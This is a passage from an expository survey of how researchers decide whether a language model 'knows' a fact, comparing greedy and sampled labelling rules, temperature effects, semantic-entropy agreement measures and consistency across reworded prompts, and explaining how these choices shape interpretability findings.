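# Deciding whether a language model knows a fact: labelling rules and their effect on interpretability findings

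## What a known or unknown label is, and why interpretability studies need one

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. During pre-training, its first phase of training, it processes a huge collection of web text, after which it can answer many factual questions without looking anything up. Interpretability is the study of the computations inside such networks. One branch studies factual recall, including how a model gets from a question about Paris to the word "France" and how the computation differs when the answer is wrong. Researchers in this branch usually start by sorting facts into those the model knows and those it doesn't, and there is more than one sensible way to do this.

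Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, repeatedly asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, "What kind of work does Scott McGrew do?" The correct answer, according to the question set EntityQuestions, is "journalist". The model's most probable answer was wrong every time, for example "film director" or "actor". When they drew answers at random according to the model's probabilities, they got "musician" and occasionally "journalist". A researcher who goes by the most probable answer would label the fact unknown, while one who accepts a single correct answer among many random draws would label it known. Both rules are defensible, because the most probable answer is the model's best single attempt, but Gekhman and colleagues reason that a model that sometimes produces the right answer must have some association with the fact.

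### From a question to a label

In this literature, a fact is a true statement that links a subject to an object by a relation, such as (Paris, located in, France). The reference answer is the one the dataset counts as correct, here "France". The labelling rule is the whole procedure that turns a model's outputs into a label such as "known" or "unknown". For each rule, the researcher chooses how to prompt the model, decode its answers, match them to the reference answer, combine the results and sort the facts into groups.

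The prompt is the text that the model receives. A model that has only been pre-trained continues text and hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so a bare question may not get a usable answer. Researchers therefore often use a few-shot prompt, which shows a few solved examples before the question. For example, a prompt in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) contains an instruction to return one short answer and not to abstain, then the capital of France with the answer "Paris", the chemical symbol for gold with the answer "Au", and finally the question under test. The examples are meant to show the format of the answer, but they can also change its content. When asked for the capital of Toledo District, PaLM 2-S gave "Belmopan" as its most probable answer after some sets of examples and the correct answer, "Punta Gorda", after others. The wording of the question matters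 too. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but offer "Hamburg" when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called".

Then the model has to produce an answer. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, an introduction to interpretability tools for non-experts, note that one Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum". At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Decoding is the choice of a token from those probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt should give the same answer each time. Sampling draws a token at random, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how far the draws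 stray from the favourite:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

As an invented example, suppose each answer is a single token and a model at T = 1 gives "actor" a probability of 60 percent, "musician" 30 and "journalist" 10. At T = 0.5, the same scores give about 78, 20 and 2 percent. As T falls towards zero, all the probability moves to "actor", which is why greedy decoding is written as T = 0 in papers. A higher temperature flattens the distribution and makes "journalist" more likely.

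A person or program must then decide whether an answer agrees with the reference answer. Exact match accepts it only if the two strings are equal after light normalisation, such as ignoring capital letters. The alternative is a grader, a second language model instructed to judge agreement. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) instructs its grader to accept an answer that is more or less specific than the reference answer, provided it still answers the question correctly. This leniency can change the label. For example, EntityQuestions gives "Hubbard County" as the reference answer to "Where is Benedict located?" If a model answered "Minnesota", the state that contains Hubbard County, exact match would reject the answer, but a grader with these instructions would probably accept it.

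Researchers usually summarise a model's answers to one question with the correct rate, P_correct, which is the share that match the reference answer under stated prompts and decoding settings. Gekhman and colleagues used ten few-shot prompts per question and took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers from each, 170 in all. They computed separate rates for greedy and sampled answers and used them to sort the facts into four grades, from HighlyKnown to Unknown. McGrew's profession fell in the grade just above Unknown.

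Other papers combine answers and set thresholds quite differently. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) credits a Llama model with latent knowledge of a fact if at least one of 50 answers at temperature 1.0 is right. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) uses temperature 0 and accepts a fact only if the model correctly answers both the original question and an independent rewording. The best of its eight small models passed this test on 20.9 percent of the 1,500 questions, and the worst on 1.5 percent. PaLM 2-S would fail the two-wording test on McGrew's profession at the first question, but would probably pass the one-in-50 test.

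### What the methods measure, and where the groups come in

The models in these studies are transformers, which turn each token of the prompt into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given token and layer is called a hidden state. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a feed-forward network, the MLP, then processes each vector separately. The model computes its next-token prediction from the last token's final hidden state.

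Causal tracing is a way of finding out which hidden states matter for an answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced it with prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They run the prompt once as it stands and record every state. They run it again with random noise on the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the probability of "Seattle" drops. In a further run they keep the noise but put a single recorded state back. The recovery is that state's indirect effect:

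IE = P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Noise lowered the probability of the answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, and restoring one state in layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues took this, together with further tests on the MLPs, as evidence that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject. This argument requires facts that the model knows. If the model does not produce the correct answer in the undisturbed run, there is no recall to damage and restore, and an average over 1,000 statements describes a mechanism only if the model handles most of them in the same way.

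Attention knockout tests how information moves between tokens. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a band of neighbouring layers and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. It fell by up to 60 percent when they blocked the subject in the middle-to-upper layers, and by 35 to 45 percent when they blocked the other words, which express the relation, in earlier layers. Here too, the queries were selected before the experiment. Geva and colleagues kept only those for which the model's next token was correct (1,209 for GPT-2), and they counted the first piece of a word, such as "Wash" for "Washington", as the answer. This selection is already a simple labelling rule, which sorts queries by whether a single greedily decoded token is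 right or wrong on a single prompt.

The logit lens scores every vocabulary token at an intermediate layer by multiplying that layer's state by the model's output matrix, which the model normally applies only to its final state. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a pseudonymous author, nostalgebraist, introduced the method in 2020. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the state at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, read at layer 20, ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. A researcher can use the lens to find the layer at which the reference answer reaches the top, then check whether it also rises for unknown facts and later falls again. This comparison requires facts labelled as known or unknown. The readings are rough. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that for two small models, the top token in more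 than half the layers was often just the input token.

A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict a label. It requires a predefined set of labels (Bau Lab teaching page), so it depends on the labelling rule more directly than the other methods do. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on the hidden states for question–answer pairs to predict whether the answer was correct, using labels from a grader. If the grader systematically rejects "NYC" where the dataset has "New York City", the probe may learn the same mistake.

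### Nobody has the answer key

The labelling rule matters because researchers can't look up what a model knows. Pre-training text is too large for anyone to read, and a model may not retain a fact that appears in it. Some researchers use popularity as a stand-in. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) use the Wikipedia page views of a fact's subject to estimate whether a model has memorised the fact, because earlier work found a strong correlation between page views and memorisation. But a correlation across thousands of subjects is weak evidence about any one of them, such as Scott McGrew. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) call assessing a model's knowledge an open problem, because there is no ground truth about what the model knows.

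The label is therefore an estimate, and sampling more answers from the same model may not settle it. For *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models. For 56 percent of the questions, all the sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the reference answer to the candidates and had the probe rank them. In 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not generated it once in 1,000 attempts. A rule based on generated answers labels these facts unknown, while one based on the probe's ranking labels them known. Recognising a supplied answer is easier than producing it, and one may reasonably hold that only production counts, but that is a choice about what "know" means, which more sampling cannot settle.

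### What philosophers ask for besides a correct answer

Epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge, has long dealt with such decisions. In its traditional analysis, which *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) applies to language models, a person knows a statement when it is true, they believe it, and their belief is justified. Fierro and colleagues set out five accounts of knowledge and translate each into a condition on a language model. Much of the disagreement between these accounts is about how to rule out lucky guesses, which are true but, most philosophers agree, not knowledge.

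On Crispin Sartwell's account, knowledge is simply true belief, and a guess isn't knowledge because it isn't connected to a system of other beliefs, as a belief must be. Applied to language models, this means that a model believes a statement in this demanding sense if it gives the statement high confidence relative to the alternatives, also believes whatever follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it. One correct greedy answer establishes truth and a weak sort of belief. A high correct rate over many samples is closer to a measure of confidence. A rule that requires the right answer to a rewording as well as to the original question, like that of Dutta and colleagues, tests a small part of coherence, since a rewording is about the easiest consequence a fact can have.

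J. L. Austin's account focuses less on the system as a whole than on its use, defining knowledge as belief that supports correct predictions about relevant matters. Under the corresponding rule, researchers test related facts. For instance, after changing the football team that a model says Lionel Messi plays for, they check whether its answers about his league and country of residence have changed too.

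Linda Zagzebski requires the true belief to come from the right kind of effort, not by accident. The closest labelling rule is one that filters out answers reached by shortcuts. When a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may be recalling her birthplace or guessing from her Swedish-sounding name, and Saynova and colleagues try to separate such cases. Justification, which Fierro and colleagues discuss under Robert Nozick's name, would require a sound chain of reasoning or a traceable source in the training text, and rules for short answers generally leave it out. Timothy Williamson treats knowledge as basic and not open to analysis. Applied to models in the simplest way, this means that a model knows whatever it asserts, and Fierro and colleagues advise against using it.

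Loose rules are most vulnerable to lucky guesses. A model that picked at random among ten common occupations would name the right one at least once in 50 tries with probability 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5 percent. Finding "journalist" among the sampled answers for Scott McGrew is therefore weak evidence by itself that the model knows his occupation. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* applies its one-in-fifty rule to identifiers in two biomedical vocabularies with many thousands of entries each. Random guesses would rarely be right there, so the rule is fairly demanding.

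Strict rules have a problem too, because they can label a fact unknown even when the model answers correctly. In a small test, Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. Together, the last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so on Sartwell's account the model does not know that they are. On Austin's account it does, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly every mammal anyone will ask about.

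## One greedy answer or many sampled answers

Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct three questions to examine one belief about platypuses. Researchers who need to sort thousands of facts usually ask one question about each and take one answer. Under the simplest labelling rule, they decode that answer greedily and label the fact known if the answer is correct and unknown if it isn't. Geva and colleagues selected their GPT-2 queries essentially this way.

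### The single greedy answer

The greedy rule needs only one answer per fact. It is also deterministic, so another researcher using the same model and prompt should get the same labels. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, a study of methods for spotting wrong answers, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) note that researchers mostly use greedy answers because these reflect the model's best choice and make results easier to reproduce.

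Using the greedy answer also suits interpretability researchers because the label describes the same output they analyse. Causal tracing on the Space Needle prompt, for example, depends on whether the model would actually continue it with "Seattle". Fifty sampled answers would give more information about the model's knowledge in general, but less about that particular run.

The weakness of labelling facts by the greedy answer is that the label depends only on which answer ranks first, however narrow its lead. Suppose a model gives the right answer to one question a probability of 0.35 and the best wrong answer 0.34. Greedy decoding returns the right answer, so the fact is labelled known. For another question, the model gives the right answer 0.45 and a wrong one 0.46, so that fact is labelled unknown, even though its right answer has a higher probability than in the first case. Changing one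 solved example in the prompt could easily swap the two labels. The first fact also gets the same label as one whose right answer has a probability of 0.99.

Greedy decoding can also miss the answer that is most probable as a whole. The probability of an answer a to a question q is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × …

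Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most probable answer. In an invented example, "Boston" is a single token with a probability of 0.40, and "New" has 0.45 because several wrong answers begin with it. After "New", the model gives "York" 0.5, "Haven" 0.3 and "Orleans" 0.2. Greedy decoding therefore produces "New York", which has a probability of 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225, even though "Boston" has 0.40.

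For short answers, choosing the most probable sampled answer instead of the greedy one seems to have a small effect on accuracy. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues compared the greedy answer with the most probable whole answer among 1,000 sampled ones. Averaged over three models, the greedy answer was right on 21.2 percent of questions and the most probable sampled one on 22.3 percent.

### How many samples it takes to see a right answer

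Sampling many answers reveals more about the model's output probabilities than a single greedy answer does. Let p be the probability that a single random answer is correct, for a fixed prompt and fixed decoding settings. The researcher draws n answers, counts the k correct ones and estimates p with the correct rate, P_correct = k/n.

The simplest rule of this kind labels a fact known if at least one answer is correct. Each draw misses with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so the chance that all n of them miss is

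P(no correct answer) = (1 − p)^n

and the fact counts as known with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table gives the chance of seeing no correct answer at all.

| p | n = 5 | n = 50 | n = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.08 | below 0.001 |

A fact with p = 0.01 therefore counts as known about 5 percent of the time with five samples, 39 percent with 50 and 80 percent with 160. Gekhman and colleagues drew 160 samples per question for their four grades in 2024. A 95 percent chance of seeing the right answer at least once would take about 300 samples. With p = 0.001, 1,000 samples all miss 37 percent of the time, so a right answer that never appears may still have some probability, and a probe may even rank it first.

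Gekhman and colleagues report the probabilities for one question, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo", which the grader accepted, 0.012. Greedy decoding has to return "BMW" here, because an answer with more than half the total probability has the most likely token at every step. Under the one-correct-answer rule, the fact would count as known about 6 percent of the time with five samples, 45 percent with 50, and almost always with 1,000. That label may be undeserved, since Gekhman and colleagues suspect that the model may have produced "Volvo" simply because the word is in the question.

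The same choice also changes how many facts count as known. Across all the questions, which ask about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, a single random answer at temperature 1 was right 13.3 percent of the time, an estimate of the average p. But 44.3 percent of the questions had at least one right answer among the 1,000 sampled. A researcher who required only one right answer would therefore label twice as many facts known as one who used greedy decoding. Gekhman and colleagues caution that some of the additional right answers may be guesses.

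Demanding more hits keeps out many of the guesses but creates a problem at the cut. Some datasets for studying hallucinations, for instance, rest on five samples per question. Take a rule that labels a fact known if at least four of five answers are correct, and a fact with p = 0.7. The chance that it passes is the chance of exactly four hits plus the chance of five:

5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.528

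So two researchers who applied this rule to the same model with fresh samples would disagree about such a fact half the time. A fact with p = 0.5 would pass 19 percent of the time, and one with p = 0.9 would fail 8 percent of the time.

Drawing more samples makes the label depend less on chance. The standard error of the correct rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for p = 0.7 is 0.20 with five samples and 0.06 with 50. If the researcher requires 40 correct answers out of 50, the same 80 percent threshold, the fact with p = 0.7 passes only 8 percent of the time. A fact with p very close to 0.8 could still get either label for any practical n, but fewer facts fall in the range where this happens.

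### What one hit in fifty predicted

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* gives evidence that counting a fact as known when at least one of 50 sampled answers is correct detects something that greedy decoding misses. Each fact pairs a biomedical term with an identifier that a model can rarely guess, such as ataxia with HP:0001251. Before any further training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's greedy answer was correct for 22 of 800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of clinical abnormalities.

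After sampling 50 answers per term to look for latent knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on all 800 pairs for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, and checked its greedy answers after each one. Terms with at least one hit took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn, and terms without a hit took 11.4. The researchers also split the terms with hits at 10 percent, or five hits in 50. Terms with five or more hits took 1.0 epochs and those with one to four took 3.4, so learning speed was related to the number of hits as well as to whether there were any.

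Common terms might get more hits and also be easier to learn, so the researchers fitted a model of learning speed that included three measures of how often a term or its code appears in the medical literature and annotation databases. After accounting for these measures, a term with a hit was still about 2.6 or 2.7 times as likely as one without to be learned in a given epoch (the paper reports both figures). This ratio is an average, since the advantage changed during training.

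The paper also gives two versions of the final result. In one, the model had learned 98.4 percent of the terms with a hit and 69.7 percent of the rest by epoch 20. In the other, the figures are 100 and 60 percent. The first version fits better with the overall figure of 71.9 percent. To produce that figure, about 8 percent of the terms must have had a hit, which is close to the estimate of about 7 percent from the average learning times. The second version would require 30 percent.

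A test on terms that the model never saw in fine-tuning gives better evidence for choosing between greedy and sampled labels. The researchers fine-tuned the same base model on 400 terms from another vocabulary, the Gene Ontology, and held back 400 more. Greedy decoding had been wrong on 379 of the held-back terms, so the greedy rule puts them all in one group. About 40 of the 379 had at least one correct answer among their 50 samples. During training, the model answered 22 of the 379 correctly at some point, but it almost never did so for terms without a correct sample.

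So the sampled labels predict how groups of facts behave, for one model and one type of fact, but they are much less certain for any single term. By the formula above, a term with p = 0.01 gets no hits 61 percent of the time, so many such terms are presumably in the group without latent knowledge. A term with p = 0.10, at the second cut, gets at least five hits only 57 percent of the time. Such errors tend to make the groups look more alike than they are, so they probably do not explain the gap in learning speed.

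Of 43 Gene Ontology terms that the model got right with greedy decoding at the start, 24 were answered wrongly at least once during training. Latent knowledge did not detectably predict which ones, but terms in the training set were much less likely to be answered wrongly than the others.

### Temperature and truncation change the probability itself

The value of p depends on the decoding settings as well as the model, so drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of p only for the settings used. In the invented example with "actor" at 60 percent, "musician" at 30 and the right answer, "journalist", at 10, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut "journalist" to about 2 percent. The one-in-fifty rule would almost always label this fact known at temperature 1, but only about 67 percent of the time at 0.5.

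Raising the temperature makes a right answer more likely to be sampled if it trails behind a favourite, and less likely if it is the favourite. At temperature 2, "journalist" rises to 19 percent, while "actor" falls to 47. If "actor" had been the right answer, a rule that requires more than half of the answers to be correct would tend to label the fact known at temperature 1 but would be more likely to reject it at temperature 2. Longer answers have more tokens at which a random draw can go wrong.

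Many researchers also truncate the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With k = 2, "actor" gets 67 percent, "musician" gets 33 percent and the correct answer, "journalist", gets zero. The chance of no correct answer is then (1 − 0)^n = 1, however many samples are drawn. With k = 1, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen share. At a share of 0.9, it would also drop "journalist", because "actor" and "musician" already cover 90 percent.

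These settings differ between studies and sometimes within one. Tan and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5 without truncation. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested 32 models with the settings recommended for each. These were temperature 1 with the top 20 tokens for recent Qwen models, temperature 1 with the top 64 for Gemma 4, temperature 0.6 for OLMo, and temperature 0 for models accessed through a company's interface. This is a sensible way to compare models as people use them, but correct rates measured under different settings don't estimate the same quantity.

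### Stable totals can hide facts that change places

Pan and colleagues tested the effect of temperature and found that it hardly changed their overall results. Their benchmark from August 2026 has 1,094 questions about facts on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. An answer counts as complete recall if it includes every documented value and no wrong one. They ran four models at temperatures 0 and 1 and kept everything else the same. The rate of complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

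That is reassuring for comparing models, but it doesn't help much with sorting facts into known and unknown, because equal totals can come from different facts. For example, a model might be asked 100 questions with two candidate answers each, and give the right answer a probability of 0.6 on 50 of them and 0.4 on the other 50. Greedy decoding gets exactly the first 50 right. Sampling one answer per question gets, on average, 30 of the first group and 20 of the second right. The total is again 50, but about 20 facts have moved from known to unknown and about 20 from unknown to known.

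Pan and colleagues also applied McNemar's test, which compares the number of questions that change from success to failure with the number that change from failure to success. If the two numbers are similar, the result is not significant, whether they are 3 and 2 or 300 and 299. All their p-values were 0.53 or more, far from significant. The p-value is the chance of an imbalance at least as large as the one observed if changes in both directions were equally likely.

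They do not report how many questions changed, but their figures imply a minimum. Gemma-4-31B had the largest difference, with complete recall on 129 questions at temperature 1 and 124 at temperature 0. If only five questions had changed, the usual two-sided exact test would have given a p-value of 0.06. For the p-value to be 0.53, at least 41 questions must have changed. At temperature 0, the model therefore lost complete recall on at least 23 of the 129 questions (about 18 percent) and gained it on at least 18 others, although the overall share of questions with complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point.

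Some of these changes would also appear between two runs at temperature 1, because each run is a random draw. This is a reason to take several samples rather than rely on a label from one draw.

Sampling can also change the totals. In *Inside-Out*, moving from the greedy answer to one random answer at temperature 1 cut accuracy from 21.2 to 13.3 percent on average, and by half for Gemma 2. Several differences between the two studies might explain their different results. The models Pan and colleagues tested are newer, generate reasoning before they answer by default, and in some cases normally run with truncated sampling, which removes many improbable wrong answers. Their measure is also unusual because a model must give two conflicting values to succeed. Neither result is enough to predict how temperature will affect a different model and set of questions.

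### Repeating an answer and getting it right

The correct rate is the share of sampled answers that match the reference answer. A researcher can also measure how often the samples agree with each other, which needs no reference answer. The two measures often correlate, since a model with a strong association tends to give the same answer each time. But a model can also repeat a wrong answer consistently, and it would then be labelled as knowing the fact under the agreement measure but not under the correct rate.

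Yin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *KA2L*, label facts by agreement among the samples. Their aim is to find questions that a model can't answer, so that people need to write answers and train the model only for those. For each question they draw several answers and sort them into clusters with the same meaning. A separate language model decides whether two answers belong together by checking whether each implies the other. If a share s_c of the answers falls into cluster c, the semantic entropy is

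SE = − Σ_c s_c ln s_c

The entropy of the sampled answers is zero if they all mean the same thing. With ten samples, it reaches ln 10, or about 2.3, if they all differ in meaning. When asked which country Häagen-Dazs ice cream comes from, one model answered Poland four times, the United States (correct) twice, Scandinavia twice, and Belgium and Jamaica once each, which gives an entropy of 1.47. A question counts as known if its entropy is below a threshold and unknown otherwise.

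The threshold that Yin and colleagues describe as dynamic is about 0.5 whatever the data. They turn each entropy into a 0 or a 1 and choose the threshold that minimises the average squared difference between the entropy and that number. For any one question, 1 is closer than 0 exactly when the entropy is above 0.5, so a threshold of about 0.5 always gives the smallest average. With ten samples, a nine-to-one split gives an entropy of 0.33, and an eight-to-two split gives 0.50, which is right at the threshold. In effect, a question counts as known if at least nine of the ten answers agree.

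Yin and colleagues describe known questions as those that the model can answer correctly with high confidence, but their label depends only on confidence, because the procedure never compares the model's answers with the correct one. Their examples with near-zero entropy are all correct, such as ten correct answers out of ten for the number of keys on a standard Windows keyboard (104). If the model had answered 101 all ten times, the label would have been the same. That would be a serious mistake for their purpose, because confident errors are what further training should correct, and the procedure would leave this one out.

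The label can also fail in the other direction. When asked which team has won the most Super Bowls, the model gave the reference answer, the Pittsburgh Steelers, in seven of ten samples, with some variation in wording. Yin and colleagues place this question among those with an entropy of 1.3 to 1.7. If the seven Steelers answers were grouped together, with two for Tom Brady and one for the Green Bay Packers, the entropy would be only 0.80, so the clustering step probably treated some of the differently worded Steelers answers as different answers.

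The labels are useful for choosing training data. On medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did about as well after training on 5,000 "unknown" questions as after training on 10,000 mixed ones. This shows that unstable answers are, on average, a good sign that a model has something to learn. The result doesn't show how many of the stable answers were wrong.

Tan and colleagues call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning as the greedy answer. They counted such errors on science and trivia questions in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Measuring agreement alone will therefore mislabel a greater share of a larger model's errors as knowledge.

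Tan and colleagues then tested whether semantic entropy could tell wrong answers from right ones. They used the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is scored as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer. This failure was almost inevitable, because they had selected these errors for their consistency and semantic entropy measures inconsistency. More surprisingly, probes on the models' hidden states also did worse on self-consistent errors. When the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, their AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.86 for these errors, compared with between 0.86 and 0.96 for inconsistent ones.

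The sampling temperature affects which errors count as self-consistent. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1 and the only alternative has a probability of 0.1, all 15 samples will give the wrong answer about 21 percent of the time. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.988, and all 15 samples will give it about 83 percent of the time.

Letting a model reason before it answers may make its wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights the same, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. With reasoning on, the rate rose in all ten comparisons, including from 38 to 51 percent for the smaller model on one set of maths problems. It also rose in all nine comparisons limited to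 problems on which both modes had made at least two errors, so the reasoning mode's higher accuracy doesn't explain the result. The questions were mathematical or multiple-choice, and the same increase may not occur on short factual questions.

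## Agreement across prompts and rewordings

Repeated sampling shows how stable an answer is under one prompt, but another prompt may produce a different answer, as happened with PaLM 2-S and the capital of Toledo District. A researcher who used only one set of solved examples in that case would not have noticed that the fact's label depended on the set. Many labelling rules therefore combine the model's answers to several versions of the prompt for each fact.

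### Examples, wording and direction

A labelling rule can vary the solved examples in a few-shot prompt, the wording of the question, or its direction. A changed answer means something different in each case.

If the model's answer changes when only the examples in the prompt change, irrelevant context was enough to change it, because the question's wording and meaning are the same. Such effects can be large. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which superficial formatting choices changed scores by up to 76 points.

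A rewording is supposed to keep the meaning, but people have to judge whether it does. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that completes "Anne Redpath passed away in" with "Edinburgh" and "Anne Redpath's life ended in" with "London". Almost everyone would agree that these two prompts have the same meaning.

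Reversing a question changes it more than rewording does. A direct question gives the subject of a fact and asks for the object, and a reverse question does the opposite. For example, a researcher can ask which bassist formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again (Bobby Paterson), or which band Bobby Paterson formed with those three (Love and Money). Both questions concern the same fact but have different answers, and a model may answer only one correctly.

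Many facts don't allow a reverse question. Scott McGrew is a journalist, but "Who is a journalist?" has too many answers to test whether a model knows he is one. Sometimes an extra detail solves the problem. Several films could have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so a usable question is "Which film directed by Paola Cortellesi premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" The director's name makes the answer unique, but it is also a clue that the direct question doesn't contain.

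### ParaRel and the first consistency scores

Tests of this kind go back to *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the ParaRel benchmark. ParaRel is now mainly of historical interest because the paper tested it on BERT and its relatives, which fill in a blank in a sentence and are tiny by current standards. But its design still shapes how researchers think about rewording.

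ParaRel has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as "X originally aired on Y" and "X premiered on Y". Each relation has between 2 and 20 patterns, with an average of 8.63. Elazar and colleagues started from one existing pattern per relation, then added rewordings from an earlier collection, from Wikipedia sentences and from their own knowledge of English. They asked graduate students whether 156 of the rewordings meant the same as the original pattern, and the students agreed in 95.5 percent of cases.

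The test puts a subject, such as the television series *Homeland*, into every pattern for its relation, and the model fills in the blank. The model can choose only from the objects the dataset lists for that relation, which makes the task easier. Consistency is the share of pairs of patterns that get the same answer for the same subject. A relation with n patterns gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs per fact.

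BERT-large, the best model on this measure, was consistent in 61.1 percent of pairs. But consistent answers can be wrong. A baseline that always chose the most common object for the relation was perfectly consistent and right on only 23.1 percent of facts. Rules that count agreement among sampled answers have the same problem.

The scores for correct answers are more useful for labelling facts. BERT-large was right on 48.1 percent of facts with the original pattern, 65.7 percent with at least one pattern, and 29.5 percent with every pattern. So about 36 percent of the facts would be labelled known if one correct answer is enough, but unknown if every pattern must give a correct answer.

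Larger models did better, but by less than one might expect. Hagström and colleagues removed ambiguous entries from ParaRel, such as a games console with both Sony and Nintendo as its maker, and tested four LLaMA models on the cleaned version. The smallest, with 7 billion parameters, was right on 67 percent of facts with the original pattern and on 36 percent with every pattern. The largest, with 65 billion, was right on 75 and 43 percent.

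Some of these failures come from the test. ParaRel fills its patterns automatically, which produces awkward sentences like "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh". The list of possible birthplaces contains both Glasgow and Scotland, but only one counts as correct for any given person. Hagström and colleagues found that awkward patterns and overlapping answers both affected consistency. If a fact counts as known only when the model succeeds with every wording, failing on one awkward pattern is enough for the fact to be labelled unknown.

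### Any wording or every wording

The rule for combining answers into one label can affect the label more than the choice of questions does. Suppose a fact has n questions and the model answers each correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one answer is correct is then 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for repeated samples, and the chance that all are correct is p^n.

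If a model answers each of four questions correctly with probability 0.9, and the outcomes are independent, it gets all four right with probability 0.66, at least three right with probability 0.95, and at least one right with probability 0.9999. But if the outcomes are perfectly correlated, so that the model gets either all four right or all four wrong, it passes each of these rules with probability 0.9, and the extra questions add no information.

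A fact with more questions is also less likely to pass the "every" rule. If the model answers each question correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a fact with two questions passes 81 percent of the time and a fact with 20 questions passes 12 percent of the time. ParaRel's relations have between two and 20 phrasings, so a relation may appear poorly known partly because it has more of them. Each additional set of few-shot examples likewise makes a fact more likely to pass an "at least one" rule and less likely to pass an "every" rule.

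BERT-large's outcomes across patterns are much closer to perfectly correlated than to independent. If it had a 48.1 percent chance of being right on every pattern for every fact, and the outcomes were independent, it would get all 8.63 patterns right for about 0.2 percent of facts and at least one right for over 99 percent. Perfect correlation would make both figures 48.1 percent. The actual figures are 29.5 and 65.7 percent. This calculation is rough because the other patterns may be harder or easier than the original. The correlation probably arises mainly because some facts are easy for a model and others are hard, whatever the wording.

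Success in one direction is a much weaker guide to success in the other, at least in one recent benchmark.

### Encoded facts and known facts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses both an "at least one" rule and an "every" rule to separate facts a model has stored from facts it can readily produce. Its benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A language model extracted the facts, wrote the questions, and then checked them against web searches. A fact was dropped if any of its questions allowed more than one answer.

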